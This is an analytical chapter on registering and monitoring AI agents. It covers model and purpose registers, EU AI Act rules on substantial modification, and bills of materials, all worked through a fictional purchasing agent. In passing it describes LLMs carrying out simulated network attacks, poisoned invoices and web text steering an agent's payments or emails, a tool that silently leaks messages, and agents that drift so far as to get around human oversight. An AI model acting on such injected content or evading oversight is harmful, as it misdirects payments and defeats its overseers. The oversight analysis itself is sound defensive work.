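Even with common tests, a model's score would depend on the tools it has during the test. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025), Brian Singer and colleagues had several popular models attack ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The models had to find a way in, move from machine to machine and, in some cases, copy data out. When they had to write the low-level commands themselves, even the larger models did not fully succeed on any of the networks. The researchers then added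 Incalmo, a program that turns requests such as "scan this network" into working commands. With Incalmo, models carried out attacks on nine of the ten networks. Smaller models that used it fully succeeded on five, so on this test the added software made more difference than model size.

Incalmo contains a good deal of hacking knowledge, so the researchers arguably measured the program as much as the models. That is a reason to record the two together. Newer models may need less help of this kind, but an overseer can't know how much less without testing them with and without it.

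Ordinary tools have smaller effects, and the effects vary between tests. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported scores with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many subjects, o3 scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% when it could browse the web and run Python code. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python, which cut its wrong answers by about 85%. A regulator therefore can't estimate a model's score with tools by adding a standard correction to its score without them.

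A high score on an ability test is stronger evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can do so with the tools it was given. If it fails, the result shows only that it failed with those tools, prompts and number of attempts. Someone else may succeed with the same model and better software. The register entry for an ability should therefore record the whole test set-up, and a low score should not exempt a model from later testing.

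Products also gain tools after release. Schnurr considers a provider that gives a chat assistant much more autonomy by adding tool use and planning. The provider could do this without changing the model. If each set of tools required a new test, the register would lose the short list that made models attractive. At one hour per test, running through the purchasing agent's 49,152 combinations one after another would take more than five and a half years. A more practical approach is to test each model with the strongest tools available and repeat the test when better ones appear. That gives a reasonable idea of the worst the model could do, but not of what a particular company's agent is likely to do.

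### The purchasing agent under a model register

If an overseer registers the three model versions that the company has approved, those three entries cover all 49,152 combinations. They also cover the sub-agent if it runs on one of the same models. If it runs on a small model below the legal thresholds, it may have no entry. The tool that forwards entire mailboxes has no entry in either case.

A model version usually stays in use for months, easily long enough to register, but outsiders have a hard time checking which model an agent uses. A chair supplier who receives an email from the sub-agent can't tell which model wrote it, and even the company must trust the provider to report the version correctly.

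Registering models does worst on the test of possible harm. Attaching the payments server lets the agent make payments but doesn't change the model's entry. Adding a paid invoice to the store rightly requires no new entry, but only because the register records nothing outside the model. Moving from one approved version of the model to another does change the entry, which is reasonable because the new version may make different mistakes with the same tools.

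A model entry identifies the developer, which is the right party to question if the model has a fault that affects many customers. But if the agent pays a deposit to the wrong supplier because the company using it set no spending limit, the overseer needs to question that company, which the entry doesn't name. A few dozen entries that change a few times a year should take little effort to maintain, although AIAL's search suggests that even this many documents can be hard to find when each developer publishes its own.

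Supporters of model registers can reply that nobody meant these entries to cover payments. An aircraft's type certificate doesn't name the pilot or the destination, and people don't consider that a defect. The laws draw a similar boundary. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. AAIF draws the boundary from the customer's side, stating that a model provider's compliance work doesn't cover the agent that another company builds with the model.

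The reply is correct, so a model register needs a second record to go with it. AAIF describes an agent that issues a refund within seconds, and the company may later have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used and which policy allowed the payment. It advises companies to store the active model version with the record of each tool request. If the company with the purchasing agent did this and the developer later reported that one of the three versions misreads prices, the company could find every purchase that version had made. From the register alone, it would know only that the faulty version was one of three it had approved.

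The reply is less convincing for ability results, because people read them as measures of how dangerous a model is. If a model scores low for fraud in a test without a payments tool, the company still doesn't know what the model would do with access to the company's bank account.

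## Registering a system by its purpose

Most public registers of AI list systems, or uses of systems, by purpose, because the same technology can be harmless in one job and risky in another. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, compare an agent that screens job applications with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may be the same model calling tools in a loop, but under the EU's AI Act the first must meet the full requirements for high-risk systems, while the second has only transparency duties.

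The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Most of the difficulties with using purpose as the unit of registration arise because an agent can do things that none of these documents mention.

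### The EU database

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. *Article 49* requires the provider of a system for one of these uses to register itself and the system in a database before putting it on the market or into service. The database also holds two other groups of entries.

| Who registers | What one entry covers |
|---|---|
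| Provider | A high-risk system |
| Provider | A system in an Annex III area that the provider has judged not to be high-risk |
| Public body | Its own use of a high-risk system |

Article 71 puts the Commission in charge of the database, together with the member states. Most of it will be open to the public. According to the recital on the database, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this part should be free, searchable and machine-readable. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control contain fewer details and go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

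The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each entry must contain. For a high-risk system, the provider gives its name and contact details, the system's trade name, the intended purpose, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. The provider adds the declaration that the system complies with the Act, the instructions for use and a "basic and concise" description of the system's data, inputs and operating logic. The provider must keep all this up to date. There is no field for the model version, the tools the system can call or the permissions it holds, though a provider could mention them in the description.

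A public body that uses a system links to the provider's entry and summarizes its assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, its data protection assessment. Private companies may register their use but don't have to. If a hundred retailers buy the same recruitment tool, the database will show who makes it but probably not who uses it.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July. The Commission had proposed that providers who judge their own system not to be high-risk should no longer have to register it, but according to Nannini and colleagues, both Parliament and Council rejected this. Under the final text, these providers must still register the system and name the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to list countries or publicly summarize why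 the exemption applies. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They did not postpone the registration article, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes the Annex III systems high-risk starts only in December 2027, so providers probably have little to register before then.

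Systems already on the market by that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that a vendor starts selling in 2027 and leaves unchanged may never need to be registered. It is unclear whether giving an agent a new tool counts as a change of design.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a part that can make a system high-risk. This change mainly affects regulated products and critical infrastructure, which the EU database doesn't cover. "Agentic AI" now appears in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine, but the registration form has no field for it.

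### The US inventory of federal uses

The US government lists its own AI by use case. An executive order of December 2020 required most civilian agencies to make a yearly inventory of their AI use cases and publish what they could. Each entry describes something an agency does with AI, such as reading handwritten forms, whether the agency built the system or bought it. So the American inventory records who uses the system, which the EU database often leaves out, but it covers only the government.

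The inventories have been incomplete from the start. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford found that roughly half or more of the agencies they examined had not published one. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information for every use. The other 15 had missing or incorrect data, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. In February 2024 the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, one of which officials said was not AI.

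These audits are better at finding faulty entries than at finding uses that nobody entered. Totals are also hard to interpret because an agency can list a general chat assistant as one use or divide it into many. In July 2025 the GAO reported that use cases at 11 selected agencies had grown in a year from 571 to 1,110, and those involving generative AI from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. A yearly inventory can record that an agency uses an agent for purchasing, but it will miss most changes to that agent.

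### When a change makes a new system

The EU AI Act has a test for when a system has changed too much to rely on its old assessment. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The test is the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), which has four clauses.

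- The change happens after the system goes on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- The change modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A change is substantial if it meets the first two clauses and at least one of the last two. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change becomes the provider of the new system. Recital 131 says providers should register substantial modifications too, but Annex VIII doesn't make clear whether this means a new entry or an update to the old one.

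As with American aircraft designs, what matters is whether the old assessment is still good evidence. The EU also has something like the supplemental certificate. Schnurr notes that, under the Commission's guide to product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

An example from Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, also shows how the clauses work. A provider assessed its recruitment software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. A retailer's HR department then uses the software to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the assessment anticipated all this, the change is probably substantial, because the purpose has changed from recruitment to promotion and the new data and video feature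 may affect accuracy. The retailer then becomes a provider with its own duties. The Act doesn't appear to require it to tell the original provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. Each could change who gets an interview. A vendor that supplied a setting for the shortlist score arguably foresaw that retailers would adjust it, but may not have assessed every value they could choose.

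The second clause also encourages providers to describe their systems broadly. The more changes a provider covers in its first assessment, the fewer will count as substantial later. That is reasonable if the provider has tested those changes, but less so if it has only listed them. Many small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them counting as substantial. Schnurr suggests checking their combined effect periodically, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance work.

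### Tools, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues apply the test to three ways in which an agent can change.

When an agent chooses tools from a documented catalogue, its choices are not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented them and assessed their risks. The same goes for searching a retrieval store and for learning from the conversation within a single session. If the purchasing agent were a high-risk system and its assessment had covered all ten tool servers, attaching the payments server would not be a substantial modification. The tool that forwards entire mailboxes is different, because the mail server's operator added it after the assessment.

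An agent may also keep learning after release, for example by updating its model's weights from user feedback. Nannini and colleagues call this a candidate for substantial modification, because the provider did not assess the changed model. But Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Providers can use this exemption for learning that stays within limits they have assessed.

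Unforeseen drift is the hardest case. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, build up memories over many sessions that alter how it works, take on tasks outside its documented use, or even learn to get around human oversight. No single event marks the change. The EU's general product rules assume that somebody modifies a product and then supplies it again, but an agent can drift without an update or a new sale. Memory falls under the first or third case, depending on whether it ends with the session.

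Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act, or legally be placed on the EU market, if its provider can't trace how its behaviour drifts. The provider has to show that the system still behaves within the limits of its assessment. Because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the provider must be able to distinguish ordinary variation from a real shift. It can do that only if it knows which tools, memory and policies were in force at the time and can replay what happened. Without those records, it can't tell whether a substantial modification has occurred, nor can it meet the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release.

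The conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, so a provider can avoid it by keeping better records. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tool catalogue, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing it when the difference passes a threshold. They concede that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. The rule could amount to a ban if regulators demand firm proof that such a system has not drifted, but many agents could comply if regulators accept reasonable monitoring. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, had published no guidance specific to agents when the paper appeared in April 2026.

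The paper's more practical proposal is that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the purchasing agent, the actions would include paying deposits and emailing suppliers, the data would include the contracts and invoices it reads, the systems would include its mail and payments servers, and the people would include those it writes to at the suppliers. Registering the agent only as "buys office supplies" would omit nearly all of this. The inventory would still need a rule for tools that appear later, such as the one that forwards mailboxes.

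### Ferrario's test for the same system

"Substantial modification" is a test for when a system stops being the same one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) connects it to a philosophical account of how an artefact stays the same thing when its parts change. On this account, an AI system's identity depends on three things.

The first is its function, such as ranking patients by urgency. The second is its trustworthiness profile, the set of commitments that define proper working in a particular setting. These might cover accuracy, fairness and security, with a way of measuring each. The third is its trustworthiness level, which combines those measurements into one overall rating at a given time. If *F* is the function, *P* the profile and *L* the level, a system is the same at times *t*₁ and *t*₂ if and only if

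*F*(*t*₁) = *F*(*t*₂), *P*(*t*₁) = *P*(*t*₂) and *L*(*t*₁) = *L*(*t*₂).

Ferrario suggests dividing the level into a few broad bands so that tiny fluctuations don't end a system's existence. A small drop in accuracy within the top band changes nothing, but a drop into the middle band should prompt a new assessment.

Ferrario argues that the Act already contains much of this. Its intended purpose corresponds to function, and its high-risk requirements correspond to the profile. It has no combined level, but it requires providers to measure accuracy and other properties.

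One of Ferrario's examples is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. By Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations alter the system's profile, so it is a different system unless the original commitments allowed for these changes.

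The level is the weakest part of the account. Taken literally, the equation turns a system into a new one whenever it moves by one band, whether it improves or gets worse. A system that drops a band in March and recovers in April would be the same system in February and April, but a different one in March. A combined score can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose the purchasing agent's level is the average of its scores for paying the right supplier and for resisting fraudulent emails. If those scores go from 96 and 96 to 100 and 92, the average stays the same, but the agent falls for twice as many fraudulent emails. Ferrario leaves the weights to the system's designers and asks them to declare and justify their choice, so an auditor could object to a simple average.

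Users may also need to hear about changes that leave a system legally the same. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, consider experts who can't explain why a new version of a model responds differently from the old one to the same input. A doctor who has learned when to trust a warning may keep relying on it after an update changes what it means. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change when it passes a threshold of relevance to their work, since notice of every update would overwhelm them. A purpose register could hold such notices under an existing entry.

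### Two copies at the same time

Deciding whether a system is still the same after a change does not settle whether two copies in use at the same time are the same system. In the triage example, the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions. If engineers at one hospital have altered their copy, a fault in that copy may or may not affect the other eleven, and the original assessment may no longer apply to all twelve.

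Ferrario claims that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems are the same, and that it leaves the question to product law when the AI is part of a regulated product. The EU's rules on medical devices, for example, let a manufacturer rely on clinical data from an equivalent device if the two are similar in technical, biological and clinical respects. But no such law covers the stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants. Authorities need a test when they decide how far to extend a recall, or when two companies sell what may be one system under different names.

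Ferrario's second example is a vendor that offers two face-recognition systems to two airports. The systems use the same open-source models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs more. The authorities say they are the same system, since passengers are queuing anyway. By Ferrario's test, they are the same if they match on every commitment in the profile, so the answer depends on whether speed is one of those commitments. This makes the dispute easier to settle but gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the profile.

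The 2026 amendments slightly weaken Ferrario's claim. Their grace period covers all units of the same "type and model" once one unit is lawfully on the market, as long as the design stays unchanged. This treats copies as members of a type, much as aviation law does. But the amendments don't define a type or model and use the phrase only to decide who gets more time.

### A chain of hospital systems

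Another of Schnurr's cases for CERRE shows how a system can get worse even when nobody has changed it. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D assigns beds based partly on System C's results.

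A's provider retrains it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had planned for such updates, so the modification is probably not substantial. But A now classifies a somewhat different group of patients as "high risk". B and C may receive inputs outside the range their vendors tested, and C may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

Article 3(23) fits C poorly because it covers changes to a system, and nobody has changed C. Ferrario's test fits better, because under it C is no longer the same system if its performance has fallen into a lower band, even though its function and commitments are the same as before. The hospital would find this out only by measuring C again after the update to A. To know that it should do so, it needs to know that C depends on A, so the entries for the two systems would have to be linked.

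### The purchasing agent under a purpose register

The purchasing agent probably doesn't belong in the EU database, because buying office supplies is not on the Annex III list. The closest match in Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents is a finance agent that checks invoices and triggers payments. That agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Otherwise, the main obligations come from data protection law.

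Suppose instead that the company keeps its own purpose register and applies the EU's test for changes. One entry, "buys office supplies and equipment", covers all 49,152 combinations. It probably also covers the sub-agent that collects prices, because that sub-agent is an internal component. Nannini and colleagues say an agent with three sub-agents could be one AI system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are on the market separately or work only as internal components.

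The entry would last for years and need little upkeep. It would also name a responsible party, since a company that builds an agent for its own use is the agent's provider. If the company had bought the agent, an entry like those in the EU database would name only the vendor. A chair supplier could look up a public entry if the agent's emails gave its registered name, but the supplier would learn little from the entry about what the agent can do.

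The result for possible harm depends on the assessment behind the entry. Adding a paid invoice rightly changes nothing. Attaching the payments server doesn't change the purpose either, because paying is part of buying. If the company assessed payments in advance, with a spending limit, it can defend not making a new entry. If it didn't, the compliance clause should catch the change, but only if somebody notices the server. The same is true of the mailbox tool.

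A purpose register can catch a new use of existing tools, which a list of parts would miss. Suppose the agent starts using its web search to judge whether self-employed suppliers can be trusted with a deposit. It has no new tool, model or permission, yet it may now be assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. If the company asked for this, the agent's purpose has changed and the system may have become high-risk. If the agent began doing it on its own, the law is unclear. Schnurr says the rule on changes of purpose is not well suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

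### Agents without a single purpose

The main objection to registering a system by its purpose is that many agents have no particular purpose. Ferrario asks whether ChatGPT's intended purpose is to answer questions, automate work or provide comfort on a bad day. Describing its purpose as generating text from prompts would not distinguish using it as a therapist from using it to review scientific papers.

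Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. At some point this may become a high-risk use, although nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system. The test for substantial modification helps little, because a general assistant was not initially assessed for a particular purpose and so has no baseline. A strict reading could turn thousands of ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a lenient one would let employers use a general product as a recruitment tool without the safeguards.

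One reply is that providers can declare limits. Nannini and colleagues say the provider of a general platform should either exclude uses such as employment, credit and healthcare, or design the platform for the strictest rules it can foresee. Under the text of the Act that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, a provider must help anyone who turns its system into a high-risk one, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may do so. Schnurr points out that a provider that has specified this may still have duties as a supplier of components, since the rule for suppliers has no such exception.

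Nannini and colleagues argue that a general disclaimer in the terms of service won't satisfy a regulator if the product makes the excluded use easy, and that the provider should also enforce the limit in software. A provider can block connections to recruitment databases, for example, but will have more trouble stopping an employee from pasting a CV into a chat. Declared limits are therefore more convincing when they cover what an agent can connect to and do than when they cover what people ask it to write. Even then, an entry such as "office assistant, not for recruitment or credit" gives an overseer little information about the remaining uses. To assess those, the overseer would need to know which tools and data the assistant has.

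## Listing the parts: bills of materials for software, AI and agents

Software suppliers can already use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a standard machine-readable list of a product's components and how they depend on one another. A similar list for an agent would describe its configuration, including the tools and data that an entry such as "office assistant" leaves out. In 2026, several research groups and the G7 governments published lists of this kind for AI.

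### How an SBOM works

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the current recommendations, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), with agencies from 13 other countries. The document sets out 17 data fields, nine of which describe the bill of materials itself, including who made it, when, and with which software.

The other eight describe each component. Five give its name, producer, version, licence and at least one identifier that a computer can look up in a database. For example, "pkg:pypi/pandas@1.5.2" identifies version 1.5.2 of pandas, a data-handling library, in the main public collection of Python packages. Two more give a hash of the component and the method used to produce it, so recipients can check that their copy is the listed one. The last records which components depend on which others.

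Components have components of their own. The purchasing agent's code might include a program that reads invoices, which in turn includes a library that opens PDF files. The company didn't choose that library and may not know it is there. CISA wants an SBOM to cover these indirect dependencies too.

An author can make an SBOM from the source code, during the build (the step that turns source code into a program a computer can run), or by analysing the finished program. One of the 17 fields records the stage, because the results can differ. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) got different results when they scanned one project in two ways. A direct scan reported a flaw in torch 2.7.1, a machine-learning library, but a scan of the project's SBOM reported none. They attribute this to the direct scan covering a separate Python installation. CISA recommends a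 new SBOM for every new version of the software, even if the update only replaces a component.

Suppose somebody finds that all versions of the PDF library before 4.2 let a damaged file take over the computer. The public notice gives the library's identifier and the affected versions. Security software searches the company's SBOMs for that identifier, finds version 4.1 inside the invoice reader, and follows the dependency links up to the purchasing agent. Without the SBOMs, somebody would have to ask every supplier whether its software contains the library.

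A match doesn't prove the agent is at risk, because the agent may never use the faulty part of the library. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the flaws in listed components are not exploitable in the product that contains them. Suppliers can therefore publish a second machine-readable document, often in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), that gives the status of a flaw in a particular product. The company's software can read both documents and drop the false alarms.

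A search that finds nothing is useful too, provided the list is complete. CISA tells authors to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld, so that nobody takes a gap to mean there is nothing to report. The author should also sign the list digitally, which shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete.

The method works less well for agents because much of an agent runs on other companies' computers. If an SBOM's author has no copy of a component, CISA says to enter its hash as unknown. That would apply to a hosted model and to any remote tool server. CISA also warns that online software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the software's supplier and its customers. It says automatic snapshots might help, but it treats the problem as unsolved and adds no fields for AI.

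### The G7's list for AI systems

For AI, CISA refers readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which it helped write and which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The guidance lists 50 elements to supplement an ordinary SBOM, and none is mandatory.

| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, version and date |
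| System-level properties | 9 | The whole system, including its components, version, data flows and area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's version, producer, hash, training and known limits |
| Datasets | 10 | The source, content, sensitivity and hash of data used with the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications and links to known flaws |
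| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

In the guidance, neither tools nor the prompt has its own element. Tools appear only as examples, once under the system's components and once under infrastructure software. So two companies could both follow the guidance while one listed every tool its agent can call and the other listed a single package that contains them all.

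Data flows do have one, and its examples suit agents well. They include the interfaces of outside services, the protocols agents use with one another, and two-way exchanges with the web. A retrieval store could go under system components, whose examples include databases. It fits less well under datasets, because the examples there are mostly data for training and testing models.

The guidance has no element specifically for changes while a system runs, so a change appears only in the version and the date of the latest update. Software updates to a component count as updates of the system, so the new tool on the purchasing agent's mail server should arguably change the date, though the company would have to notice the tool first.

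The working group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own. It recognised that this information could help people judge the damage from a compromised system and that agents are making it more relevant. It decided against a separate element, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules. That decision is understandable for a text that needed consensus, but a separate element could have distinguished an agent that drafts a payment for someone to approve from one that sends the money.

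### AgentRiskBOM

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an agent bill of materials built around what an agent may do. This bill of materials links to an ordinary SBOM for software packages and to existing records for the model, and adds ten groups of fields.

| Field group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version, where it runs |
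| Prompts and policy | Hashes of prompts, control over changes, which inputs to trust |
| Tools | Source, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Retrieval stores, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Maximum number of steps, access to code, browser and network |
| Autonomy | Level of autonomy, required approvals, emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory |
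| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrievals and approvals |
| Provenance | Date, signature, links to other lists |

The entry holds hashes of prompts rather than their text, so a company can show that a prompt has changed without publishing it. Fields can also contain "unknown" or "not applicable".

Dutta and Moharir tried the format on 13 open-source agents. These included coding assistants such as Aider and OpenHands, agents that answer questions from documents such as PrivateGPT, and multi-agent systems such as AutoGen. All 13 entries fitted the format. They then compared it with three older kinds of list on 16 dimensions, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. (AI-BOMs and ML-BOMs are existing lists that cover models and, to varying degrees, their training data.)

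| Dimensions | SBOM | AI-BOM | ML-BOM | AgentRiskBOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software dependencies, model details and dataset origins (3) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompts, tools, permissions, autonomy, memory and other agent features (13) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Total (16) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

Dutta and Moharir chose the dimensions themselves, and on 13 of them their own format, AgentRiskBOM, gets the full score while the older formats get zero. The totals are good evidence that the older formats leave out most of what makes an agent risky. They do little to show that AgentRiskBOM is the best way to fill the gap, since someone who chose 16 questions about training data could give it a score near zero.

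Another of their tests is closer to what a register has to do. They made up to three random changes to each agent's entry, 33 in all, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, switching off a log or removing a required approval. A program that compared the old and new entries found all 33 and classified each one correctly. But every change was in a declared field, and the program did not look at a running agent. The test therefore shows that software can spot a change once somebody has recorded it, but not how often a company would record it. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations.

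Their results also suggest that many agents lack the records needed to fill in such an entry or investigate an accident. On a 100-point scale of how well investigators could reconstruct an incident, the coding assistants averaged 34.6 and the document-search agents 21.0.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) released another format like AgentRiskBOM, with a program that checks entries against it. Unless suppliers settle on one format, a buyer may receive lists that its software can't compare.

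### Links between the parts

A complete list of parts can still leave out how they work together. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that share a memory. One searches the web, and the other sends email. The first can hand its task to the second, so text from a web page may influence an email. A plain list would contain two agents, two tools and a memory, whether or not either agent could hand over work. In the example, a person must approve every email, but a list that mentions "approval" without linking it to the email tool doesn't show which action needs approval.

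AgentFlow is a program that reads an agent's source code to identify the agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and safeguards. It then records which parts belong to which agent, which agents can call tools or hand over to other agents, and where information can flow. Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three existing programs on 100 open-source projects.

| Tool | Components listed | Links between an agent and its parts or another agent |
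|---|---|---|
| Trusera AI-BOM | 3,615 | 0 |
| Drako Agent BOM | 971 | 0 |
| Cisco AI BOM | 141 | 20 |
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | 926 |

Trusera produced the longest lists, but most of the entries were models, software packages and similar items, and none were agents, tools or prompts. Drako found agents and tools and reported 107 relationships, but none of these showed which agent could use which tool.

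These counts don't show how many of the links are correct, but a separate test gives some idea. Wang and colleagues used AgentFlow to search 5,399 projects for places where a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, and it flagged 238. They checked a sample of 100 individual reports by hand and judged 73 to be real risks. Most of the other 27 did have a path from prompt to tool, but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool, for instance because it could only read files. They also checked 100 unflagged agents with powerful tools and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed.

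One cause of the missed risks was code that attaches tools while it runs. AgentFlow would probably find the purchasing agent's link to its mail server, but it couldn't detect the tool that the server's operator will add at eleven o'clock.

### Listing what a tool server offers

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) describes a bill of materials for tool servers, called the "Semantic MCP-BOM". It contains each tool's description, input specification and security labels. The labels mark risky inputs, such as the recipient of a message, and show whether a tool supplies private data or sends data out. Other fields record whether the server checks its inputs and keeps a log.

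To find out which fields matter, one study built email, document and cryptocurrency servers, each in a careless and a hardened version. It checked each version for four common mistakes, such as accepting any address as a recipient. Of the 24 combinations of server, version and mistake, the mistake was present in 12. The full list exposed all 12. A list of components exposed none, and neither did a list of input specifications.

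The two zeros result partly from the test's design, because the checking rules need labels that the shorter lists lack. Requiring the labels is still sensible, because an input specification can show that a tool accepts any text in a field called "channel" but not that this field decides where confidential data goes.

The full list's false alarms are a bigger concern, since it raised nine among the 12 combinations that had no mistake. A checker that flagged all 24 combinations would also have found every mistake, with only three more false alarms. Comparing two versions of the same server looks more useful. Findings fell for all three servers, from 27 to 16 in total, when Hao and Tan added safeguards. A company could make the same comparison whenever a supplier updates a server, to look for changes in the descriptions or inputs.

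Hao and Tan also show that no such list can establish what an agent did. If one tool reads private mail and another sends messages, the list shows that private mail could leave the company, but only a record of the actual calls can show that it did.

### An entry for the purchasing agent

The entry below combines these formats to describe the purchasing agent at 9 a.m. on the day it orders the desk chairs. The version numbers, hashes and limits are fictional.

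| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3.2, buys office supplies and equipment |
| Owner | Head of procurement |
| Entry | Version 14, made at start-up, 5 October 2026, 09:00 |
| Software | 212 packages, in a linked SBOM |
| Model | Model B, version of 12 August 2026, runs at the provider, hash unknown |
| Prompt | Hash 7c1e…, owner approves changes |
| Mail server | Version 2.4, remote, tools "read message" and "send message", description hash a90b…, program hash unknown |
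| Web search server | Version 1.8, remote, tool "search", description hash 33d7…, program hash unknown |
| Payments server | Version 5.0, remote, attached when needed, tool "pay", description hash e45c…, program hash unknown, a person approves payments above $1,000 |
| Retrieval stores | Supplier contracts, past invoices (updated hourly), content hashes not recorded |
| Memory | Agent keeps notes for 90 days |
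| Sub-agents | One at a time, same model, mail server only |
| Links | Web pages, emails and invoices can influence payments |
| Logs | Every tool call and approval, for one year |

An overseer can learn much more from this entry than from one for the model or the purpose. It shows that the agent can spend money and when a person has to approve, and it covers the sub-agent. If somebody finds a flaw in version 2.4 of the mail server, the company can search once to find every agent that uses it. A full entry would also name the producer of each part, so the company would know whom to ask. The listed permissions are still narrower than the agent's authority, which includes whatever other programs do on its behalf.

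Keeping the entry can take little work, because software can fill in most of the fields. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project. But the company shouldn't show the whole entry to a chair supplier, because a fraudster could exploit the fact that nobody checks payments below $1,000. Radanliev and colleagues give ordinary reviewers a version without the security-sensitive details and let only auditors and administrators see the full list. An outsider would probably need a similar version.

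### Changes that leave the entry the same

The entry becomes inaccurate when the mail server's operator adds the tool that forwards entire mailboxes. That change is at least visible in the server's tool list.

A change to an existing tool can go unnoticed. Suppose the operator rewrites the program behind "send message" so that it also stores a copy of every message with an advertising firm. The tool keeps its name, description and inputs, and its version number stays at 2.4 because the operator chooses that number and has not changed it. A hash of the program would be different, but the company has no copy of the program to hash. Every field in the entry still matches what the company can see, even though the agent now leaks every message it sends with the tool.

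The store of past invoices has a different problem, because its contents change every hour. A fraudster can email a false invoice that gives a new bank account for a familiar supplier, and an automatic process files it in the store. The agent later reads the invoice and pays the wrong account, even though the agent's parts have not changed.

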